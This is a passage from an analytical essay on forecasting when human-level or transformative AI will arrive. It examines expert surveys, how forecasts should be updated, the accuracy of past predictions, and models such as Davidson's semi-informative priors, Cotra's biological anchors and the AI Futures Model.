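0.2 + 0.8 × 74% = 79%

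### Revisions should not be predictable

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The correction for elapsed time follows this rule. In 2023 there was a 10% chance that HLMI would arrive by 2027, which would raise the probability for 2100 to 100%, and a 90% chance that it would not, which would lower it to 74%. The weighted average is 77%, the same as her original estimate.

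The rule applies to evidence as well. Suppose she says 77% today but is 80% sure that next year's AI systems will persuade her to say 82%. She must then expect to fall to 57% if they don't, because

0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 57% = 77%

A coherent forecaster can expect to change her estimate, but she can't expect it to rise on average, or to fall on average. If she can't imagine it falling far enough to offset a possible rise, she already has a reason to give a higher figure now.

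Median dates for advanced AI tend to move later as long as it has not arrived, and the small chance of an early arrival balances this. A long run of moves to earlier dates is therefore more surprising than it looks.

### Why survey dates have moved earlier

The ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, and nearly all of its 19-year fall came after that. The date for FAOL rose by 28 years over the same period and only then began to fall. A forecaster should find out what caused the recent moves before drawing conclusions from them. Researchers may have received new information or been slow to react to information they already had, or the surveys may have reached different people.

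The best way to rule out a changed sample as the reason for a changed estimate is to ask the same people twice. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents from the 2016 ESPAI (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They received 84 replies and could match 49 of those people to their earlier answers. The 50% date for HLMI among these 49 moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could easily be due to chance.

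The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time gave a 50% date of 2060 for HLMI, compared with 2058 for the 2016 respondents when analysed in the same way. The new group's date was no earlier even though their target was easier, as machines only had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Forecasts for HLMI therefore did not generally move earlier in those years, but researchers did come to expect several nearer milestones sooner. For example, their 50% date for a machine that can write a New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034.

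The 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 waves is hard to attribute to a change in the sample, since the venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 made little difference. Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who gave dates for HLMI and found that a difference that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = .0001). Even the people who gave probabilities instead put the 50% date 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years for the whole 2022 sample. ChatGPT could not have drawn many newcomers into the 2023 sample, because AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2022 and ChatGPT only came out that November. An influx of newcomers is harder to rule out for the 2024 wave.

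LEAP participants who answered the same question twice also changed their minds, but only slightly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

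That leaves new information and slow updating, and there is evidence for both. Researchers had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 by October 2023, which was a good reason to change their forecasts. But some of their answers were out of date. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that in 2022 they thought AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, although AI could perhaps already do it. Patrick Levermore, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, had judged in February 2023 that a similar milestone had been met. Some respondents may have had a stricter standard in mind, but many may well not have tried the latest systems.

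### Should we shift the dates again?

Some forecasters argue that since the dates have moved earlier each time, we should expect them to do so again and make the adjustment now. This makes sense if researchers only react to part of the evidence at a time. The 50% date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 waves, and then five years between the 2023 and 2024 waves, which were about equally far apart. If each later move is 5/13 as large as the one before it, the moves still to come add up to

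5 × (5/13) / (1 − 5/13) = 3.1 years

and the date settles at about 2039. This is the shift that slow updating alone would justify, and two moves are very little evidence for any pattern.

Extending the trend in a straight line gives much more extreme results. Portfolio points out that the expected wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 between the 2016 and 2024 waves. At that rate it would reach zero in about 2030, or in early 2027 if we start from the 2022 wave instead. Both dates come entirely from changes in opinion, so neither is evidence about machines.

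The rule would also have failed recently. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 19 surveys going back to 1972 and found that most put human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, but that forecasts had moved later since 2016, mostly to between 2040 and 2070. A forecaster who extended this trend in 2019 would have moved her date later just before survey forecasts moved sharply earlier.

The median forecast for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus has already reversed direction once. It fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to roughly five, but 80,000 Hours reports that the median date then moved two years later in the year to February 2026. About half of that shift would occur if forecasters gave AGI the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, because the median would stay the same number of years away and so move one year later every year.

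Sarma and colleagues think the evidence for earlier dates is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards them. They would be right if these methods were independent, but the people behind them watch the same AI systems and read each other's work.

A forecaster does better to ask how the AI systems released since December 2024 would have changed the latest respondents' minds. This might lead her to a date well before 2042, but she could explain her reasoning and others could dispute it.

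### Why a new median may not change the figure for 2100

The probability by 2100 can stay almost the same even after a justified shift in the median (the 50% date). The table shows three ways of moving the 50% date of the 2023 HLMI curve from 2047 to 2042, assuming a constant hazard after the 50% date.

| Change to the curve | By 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| 50% date moves to 2042, 80% date stays at 2110 | 77% |
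| Every date moves five years earlier | 78% |
| Every waiting time shrinks by about a fifth | 83% |

Faster progress mostly moves probability from the 2040s and 2050s to the 2030s, all of which are before 2100. The probability of HLMI by 2100 can rise only if some of the 23% assigned to later dates moves before 2100 too. Much of that 23% comes from people who think HLMI will take centuries, and a year of good progress in chatbots may not change their forecasts. Even if every date moved 13 years earlier, the probability by 2100 would rise only to about 81%.

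FAOL is more sensitive because its median is close to 2100, so a shift in the forecast moves more probability across that year. When the median moved from 2116 to 2098, the probability of FAOL by 2100 rose from about 44% to just over 50%.

### How accurate past forecasts have been

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

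Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 ESPAI's median forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of deciding to, so he allowed for that year by comparing what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023 with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. He judged that 10 of the tasks had happened, while the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if they had put every task 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had put every task 1.5 times as close. At that point, there was no sign that researchers were generally too cautious or too optimistic.

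The score is weaker evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22. However, Levermore rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability the researchers had given, which probably made their score a little worse. He found that AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. The slow areas matter for HLMI because it requires machines to do everything.

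Forecasters in the XPT did much worse on AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI benchmarks and competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned in 2022 to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
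| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These are bad misses, but they share a cause. All four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so anyone who underestimated that would have got all of them wrong.

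The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecasts for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 were $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual participants did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat that rule.

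More recent one-year forecasts have been more accurate about benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed predictions that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most of them followed AI closely, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
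| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath and too high on SWE-Bench. Their largest error was on revenue. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that even with the correct one, typical growth assumptions would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

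In 2026 progress again came faster than most people expected. Between 20 April and 11 May, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

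In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a member of LEAP's panel who writes about AI timelines, reports the same pattern in his own predictions. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He says this was partly because he put his forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and the faster one continued. Like most forecasters, he was right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

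Some of these reviews may exaggerate the surprises, because people are more likely to write about a forecast that failed than about one that came out roughly right. A similar dispute arose over Metaculus's record. Its community had a Brier score of 0.237 on one set of AI questions, hardly better than always answering 50%. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* objects that this set was only a small subset. In a review of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones, the platform's forecasts clearly beat simple baselines.

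The record suggests that people predict best when they can extend a recent trend, but there is no such trend for 2100. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) concluded that recent trends were the best guide after scoring 0.22 on his own predictions about AI. He had been less accurate when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a sense that a field was fashionable.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

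Sceptics often say that experts have always predicted human-level AI within twenty years. Some of the early predictions did fail. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of such predictions, also includes I. J. Good, who in 1965 expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Hans Moravec, who in 1988 gave the date as 2010.

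These predictions were 20, 35 and 22 years ahead. Later surveys gave longer waits, such as 39 years among participants at a 2011 conference and 45 years in the 2016 ESPAI. So the predicted wait has not always been twenty years, and it was usually longer in surveys of groups. A few famous failures are also not a fair sample of predictions. Zhang and colleagues note that AI Impacts had counted about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, of very mixed quality. In the surveys they reviewed, every group's combined date was after 2030, so none can be counted as a failure yet.

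Even a forecast that stayed twenty years away could be reasonable. With a constant hazard of 3.4% a year, the median is always twenty years ahead, and a forecaster can repeat it every year without contradicting herself. But she should notice if she repeats it for too long. At that hazard, the chance of no arrival in the 61 years from 1965 to 2026 is

0.5^(61/20) = 12%

This is low enough to make us doubt that the hazard was so high in the early decades. It is much weaker evidence about the hazard now, when the computers and methods are completely different. Simon's failure is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will arrive soon, but little reason to think it will not arrive by 2100.

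### Does short-range accuracy carry over to 2100?

The available evidence suggests that adopting the 2100 figure of whoever has the best forecasting record so far would not help much. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risks up to 2100. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but this could easily have been chance. Levermore looked for evidence on whether good short-range forecasters are also good long-range ones and found none either way.

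One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades. They disagree more about how strongly high scores indicate that AI can replace people than about how fast scores will rise. Good results on a benchmark with clean tasks and instant feedback can't settle that disagreement.

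How much a surprise should change the figure for 2100 depends on how much more likely it was under one view than the other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that current methods will be enough, in which case HLMI has a 97% chance by 2100, and a 30% chance that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, in which case it has a 30% chance. Her figure for 2100 is

0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 30% = 77%

Then benchmark scores rise much faster than she expected. If this was twice as likely on the first view as on the second, her odds for the first view go from 7:3 to 14:3 and her figure for 2100 rises to 85%. If it was only 1.2 times as likely, her figure rises to 79%. Someone who thinks such a rise was equally likely on both views should not change her figure.

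In the Cybernews poll of researchers, according to Playtech.ro, 52.4% said that AGI would require a breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were enough, and 26.2% said they might be. For researchers who think a breakthrough is needed, another high score on a familiar kind of test is weak evidence about whether advanced AI will arrive by 2100. A result that seemed to require an ability they think current methods lack would be much stronger evidence.

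One possible example comes from mathematics. Respondents to the 2024 ESPAI gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Todd. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that an AI had solved one, although mathematicians may need several years to check the proof. If it holds, the median was about 28 years too late. But the same survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, twelve years earlier. It would be strange to expect machines to match mathematicians at every task and then need another decade to solve a famous problem, so the 2054 answer may never have been a good guide to what researchers believed. The error would then be a reason to trust their individual answers less, not just to move all their dates earlier.

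### When to reuse an old estimate

A forecaster can reasonably reuse an old figure for 2100 if the milestone clearly hasn't arrived and the original curve put little probability on the years that have since passed. She should apply the correction for elapsed time, give the date of the original answers, and check that any condition attached to them, such as undisrupted science, still holds.

If the same group has answered again, the newer answers are usually better. But old and new figures are only comparable if the analysts used the same method. The 2016 answers give a date for HLMI of 2061 with AI Impacts' method and 2058 with the one Zhang and colleagues used, so a three-year difference between two published dates may reflect only a difference in method.

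An old estimate needs to be redone when an assumption it depended on turns out to be wrong. For instance, 80,000 Hours points out that the XPT superforecasters' predictions about growth in the computing used to train AI have already failed. If a forecaster got a late date for AGI by assuming that this growth would be slow, she has to work out the date again using the right growth rate, because moving it a few years earlier won't fix her reasoning.

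It also helps to decide in advance what would justify making a new estimate, because it is easy to explain away each surprise as it comes. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such signs for people who expect AGI to take a long time: AI completing, on its own, software projects that last several weeks, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be hard to reconcile with the view that current methods are far from enough, so it could raise the probability for 2100 as well as move the median date earlier. A decade in which AI kept improving on benchmarks but took over very little real work would be a reason to lower that probability.

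Karnofsky's estimate of a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 dates from August 2021. If his 10% chance by 2036 is spread over the period at a constant hazard, about 3.5 percentage points of it fell before 2026. Transformative AI had not arrived by then, and correcting for this lowers the two-thirds estimate only to 65%. The evidence he used is more out of date than this small correction suggests, because it included the 2016 ESPAI survey and AI Impacts has run three more waves since then. Two thirds might still be about right, but a forecaster who wants to defend it today should work it out again from current evidence.

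## Extending priors and models to 2100

Two of the three inputs behind Karnofsky's two-thirds estimate came from models rather than surveys. Tom Davidson, then a colleague of his at Open Philanthropy, got about 20% by 2100 from the number of years researchers have tried and failed to build AGI. Ajeya Cotra, another colleague, got about 80% from a forecast of when enough computing power will be affordable. Both methods need assumptions about the second half of the century that nobody can check yet.

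### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally plausible before the first day. The answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

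Laplace's rule of succession works for failures too. If each year of AI research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then after m failed years the chance of success in the next one is 1/(m + 2). Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. It starts counting in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. That gives 70 failures by 2026 and a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year.

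To reach 2100, we multiply the chances of failing in each of the 74 years that remain. Each denominator cancels the next numerator:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 144/145 = 71/145 = 49%

so the probability of AGI by 2100 is 51%. The hazard falls by half along the way, to 0.7% a year, because each failure makes the high values of the unknown chance less credible.

The rule gives probabilities that are too high for the early years of AI research. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month. Trial length no longer matters for the 2100 estimate (monthly trials also give 51%), but the excessive starting probabilities still inflate it.

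### A lower chance of early success

Davidson's remedy is to keep one imaginary success and add more imaginary failures. With b of them, the chance of success on the first trial is 1/(1 + b), and the chance of success within k more years, after m failures, is

k / (b + m + k)

In Laplace's rule, b is 1. If the first-trial chance is 1/300, b is 299 and the probability by 2100 is 74/(299 + 70 + 74), or 17%.

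Davidson's central choice is 1/300, which implies a 50% chance of success within 299 years of the start and a 25% chance within 100 years. He chose it by comparing AGI with several other kinds of achievement. He most trusts the comparison with ambitious technologies that a scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years, but allows for failed projects that such a list leaves out. From this he derives a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. Inventions that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a chance below about 1/130. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, though he doubts that AGI is much like a conjecture. He considers all of these arguments weak and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

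The table applies the formula to 2100 with different first-trial chances and start dates. Davidson suggests 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols, and 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable.

| First-trial chance | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16% | 51% | 73% |
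| 1/50 | 15% | 38% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 13% | 30% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 10% | 17% | 19% |
| 1/1000 | 5% | 6% | 7% |

The start date greatly affects the estimate only for someone who expected AGI to be easy. For someone who expected it to be hard, with a first-trial chance of 1/1000, moving the start by 350 years changes the result by about two percentage points.

One could move the start date back to 5000 BC, arguing that people have always tried to automate their work. If every year counts equally, this lowers the central figure from 17% to about 1%. But technology changed far more slowly in ancient times, so Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability by 2100 is 11% to 13%.

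The formula also shows that the failures so far should count for little if the first-trial chance was already low. With a first-trial chance of 1/300, the probability of success within 74 years is 20% before any failures and 17% after seventy years of them. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lower the probability from 99% to 51%. Someone who uses this model and gives AGI a very low probability by 2100 must have thought from the start that it would take many centuries, because the failures since 1956 can't justify such a low figure.

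How quickly the probability falls with each failure depends on the number of imaginary successes. Davidson prefers one but thinks a half is also reasonable. The choice changes the probability by 2100 more, in percentage points, than the probability by 2036. Counting from 2020 with a first-trial chance of 1/100, he gets a probability of advanced AI of 8.9% by 2036 and 33% by 2100 if he uses one imaginary success, and 6.4% and 23% if he uses a half.

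A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that nobody can say what the "first trial" of AI research was, let alone give it a sensible probability. Davidson can answer that he sets this probability from the chance of success over longer periods, such as the first century of work, which does not depend on how we divide the time into trials. That answers the objection about trials but leaves the harder problem of how to estimate the chance of success in a century.

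### Counting researchers or computation

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people than a year in the 1960s did. Davidson therefore tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He sets the chance of success on the first trial so that the results are the same as before for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014.

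AI has grown faster than that. The number of peer-reviewed papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades, and at that rate one year contains as many trials as 2.5 years in an ordinary field. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 count as 159, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as 40. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then

40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

which is about twice the 4% that Davidson gets from calendar years.

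Extending the calculation from 2026 to 2100 at the same growth rate gives a probability of 28%, but the total number of researcher-years would have to grow about 2,300-fold, which is hard to imagine. If the growth rate dropped to 4.3% in 2036, the probability would be 16%. That is slightly less than the 17% from counting calendar years, because the rapid growth so far gives past failures more weight.

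In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation ever used to develop one AI system. This produces higher figures because computation has grown so fast. The price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson assumed a further 100-fold fall by 2036. The probability by 2036 is 7% if the largest training run then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. After including other versions, some of which start the count much later, he settled on 15%.

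His overall estimate is a mixture of all three, with some weight on AGI being impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial chance, per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on starting in 2000 instead of 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
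| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

These weights predate the research, so Davidson updates them for the failures since. Suppose a forecaster had started with equal weight on Laplace's rule and on a first-trial chance of 1/300. The probability of 70 years of failure was 1/71, or 1.4%, under Laplace's rule and 299/369, or 81%, under the alternative. The weight on Laplace's rule should therefore now be less than 2%, and the combined probability for 2100 is 17%. A mixture can thus include some very optimistic priors without raising the estimate much.

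Karnofsky's summary gives 13% by 2060, between Davidson's central figures of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. These figures imply a hazard of about 0.5% a year until 2036 and about 0.2% afterwards. Most of that drop comes from the inputs. Davidson had fairly detailed forecasts of researchers and computation until 2036, but he calls his forecasts for later years crude.

The 20% is also meant as a starting point. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how many researchers and how much computation the field had used, and that AGI had not arrived. That person would not know that AI can write software. People who know this have evidence that the model leaves out, and many of them consider it the most important evidence.

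### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses much more specific evidence to forecast transformative AI, which Cotra defines as software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Its central idea, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, is to treat computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky says he finds Cotra's forecast the most informative.

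The forecast has four parts.

1. *The computation needed.* Cotra estimates how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. The brain offers some reference points. If it does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, a person's brain does about 10^24 by the age of 30. At the other extreme, she puts the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution at about 10^41. Several of her estimates fall in between, and suppose that engineers train a network about as powerful as the brain. For these, the cost depends on how long each attempt at a task lasts before the network can learn from the outcome. Attempts that last a year need about 30 million times as much computation as attempts that last a second.
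2. *Algorithmic progress.* Better methods reduce the computation needed. OpenAI found that the amount required to reach a given score on a well-known image-recognition test fell by a factor of 44 in seven years.
3. *Hardware prices.* Each dollar buys more computation as chips improve.
4. *Spending.* Companies may pay for larger training runs, up to some share of the economy.

The last three parts multiply together into what modellers call effective computation. Davidson's report has enough numbers for a rough example. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $4.6 million, so a dollar bought 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP. Suppose that by 2036 a dollar buys 100 times as much and the largest training run costs $100 billion, which is at the high end of Cotra's tentative forecast. Suppose also that better methods halve the computation needed every three years, a total gain of about 40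 times. The effective computation is then

10^11 × 6.5 × 10^18 × 40 = 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP

The largest run in 2036 covers the first 7.4 of the 17 powers of ten between 10^24 and 10^41. If a forecaster thinks the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the run has a 44% chance of being enough.

Cotra's own distribution was more detailed and did not rely only on the high end for spending. It reaches about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, which Karnofsky rounded to 80%. The 2100 figure could not have been much higher, because she gave 10% weight to the possibility that all her reference points are far too low. Even if the world could afford to repeat the computation of evolution, her estimate would be about 90%.

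Cotra's curve gives the probability that the computation needed for transformative AI is affordable, not the probability that transformative AI exists. She expected the curve to overestimate the second probability for the first few years, because companies would also need data and testing, and to be roughly right for 10 to 50 years ahead. She expected it to be too low for dates such as 2075, because researchers may well have found an entirely different route by then. On her view, 78% is therefore an underestimate for 2100.

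That is plausible, but the correction only works in one direction if her compute requirements are high enough. If brains do much more computation than she assumed, or if the hard part is something other than computation, the curve is too high for 2100 as well. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits. For example, the evolution estimate is a very poor guess at what engineers will need, but if 10^41 FLOP were affordable, it would be surprising if nobody could build transformative AI with it.

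### Other people's inputs and another requirement

The XPT asked participants about some of the inputs to Cotra's model, which lets us test how much of her result comes from her forecasts of computation. Hadshar reports that if we use the superforecasters' median answers but keep Cotra's estimates of the computation needed, the model gives about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100.

The gap between the two versions is 26 percentage points in 2050 but only 17 in 2100. Slower progress in hardware and spending mainly delays when a given amount of computation becomes affordable, and a delay of twenty or thirty years matters less by the end of the century. The slower progress moves the median to about 2080.

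We should not read 61% as the superforecasters' opinion. Their inputs imply about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly in a later survey, they gave 3.8%. That survey defined transformative AI as causing economic growth above 15% in a year. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a ninefold gap. Many superforecasters must have doubted that Cotra's amounts of computation would be enough, or that transformative AI would make the economy grow that fast.

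Epoch AI's Direct Approach changes the requirement instead. It starts from measurements of how regularly language models' errors in predicting text shrink as training computation increases. The smaller these errors are, the longer the passage a judge needs to tell the model's writing from a person's. Epoch AI estimates how much training would make the two indistinguishable over a passage as long as a transformative task would require, such as a scientific paper. In the definition Hadshar quotes, the result is the date when AI reaches human-level performance on such a task.

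If C is the computation used in training and the excess error shrinks in proportion to C^(−a), the length of the passage a judge needs grows in proportion to C^a. If a is 0.15, making the passage ten times longer takes 10^(1/0.15), or nearly 5 million, times as much computation. So if two people agree on all the measurements, but one pictures a transformative task as a paper and the other as a book ten times as long, their estimates of the computation required will differ by almost seven powers of ten.

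This still improves on guessing from comparisons with brains, because researchers can check the measurements against new models. It does little to improve the late part of the curve. Epoch AI also has to forecast how much computation companies will buy and assume that a pattern seen in today's models continues across many more powers of ten.

### Task lengths and the AI Futures Model

More recent models extend trends in what AI can do, without reference to the brain. The main trend is in the time horizon, METR's measure of the longest software task that AI can complete at a given success rate.

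AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built the *AI Futures Model* (2025) to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The modellers extend the time-horizon trend until it reaches a length that they think corresponds to this milestone. They then adjust for a probable slowdown in the growth of computation and staff, for AI speeding up AI research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Later stages of the model cover how quickly an Automated Coder would lead to AI that can do all AI research, and then to superintelligence.

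In 2026 the group began to give most weight to a different trend, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, estimated that AI made these programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

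The assumptions in this calculation are easy to dispute. If the extra speed doubles every ten months, the result is 42 months, but no reasonable doubling time gives a date such as 2070. If there is still no Automated Coder in 2040, the trend must have broken or the milestone requires something the trend doesn't measure. In either case, the model can't be used to calculate what happens next.

AI Futures Project suggests as a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far, and would not confidently extend the time-horizon trend for thirty years. If we take this rule to mean an even chance of lasting as long again, the chance that a trend of age m survives another k years is m/(m + k), a formula closely related to Laplace's rule. METR's series begins in 2019, so the trend is about seven years old. The formula gives it a 7/(7 + 30), or 19%, chance of lasting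 another 30 years and a 9% chance of lasting until 2100.

Changes to the model's structure have also moved its dates by years. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April version, and according to AI Futures Project these changes affected its authors' views more than the new evidence did. One error in the old version was ignoring that software research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Eli Lifland, another of the modellers, moved his median date for AGI from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and then to 2035 by January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). As with the surveys, such shifts in the median barely change the probability for 2100, which depends more on how likely one thinks the trend is to fail.

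### When growth in computation slows

The trends can't continue for long. AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and had been growing about fourfold a year. AI Futures Project calculates that at this rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. By then, either AI will have transformed the economy or revenue growth will have slowed, and growth in spending on computation will have to slow too.

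*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the effect on time horizons with a simple proportion:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past computation growth) × future computation growth

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending until 2030, then assumes that computation keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. The delays are longer for longer tasks and higher success rates, because the trend reaches them only after the exponential growth rate has fallen.

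For example, suppose AI can complete 16-hour tasks, the time horizon doubles every four months, and a milestone requires tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Reaching the milestone takes seven doublings, or 28 months. If computation grows at half its former rate, the wait is 56 months. At a tenth of the rate it is 23 years, and if growth stops, the formula implies that the milestone never arrives.

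"Never" is too strong, because the formula assumes that better methods come only as fast as computation grows. If the stock of computers stopped growing, researchers would still have an enormous number of them and could go on having ideas. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI. But testing new software ideas also takes computation, so it would be just as wrong to assume that software progress would continue unaffected.

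The rough example of biological anchors shows how this affects a figure for 2100. In that example, effective computation grew about tenfold every two years from 2020 to 2036, which gave a 44% chance of success. The table varies only what happens after 2036.

| Growth after 2036 | By 2036 | By 2100 | By 2100, if not by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 44% | 0% |
| Tenfold every 20 years | 44% | 62% | 33% |
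| Tenfold every 10 years | 44% | 81% | 67% |

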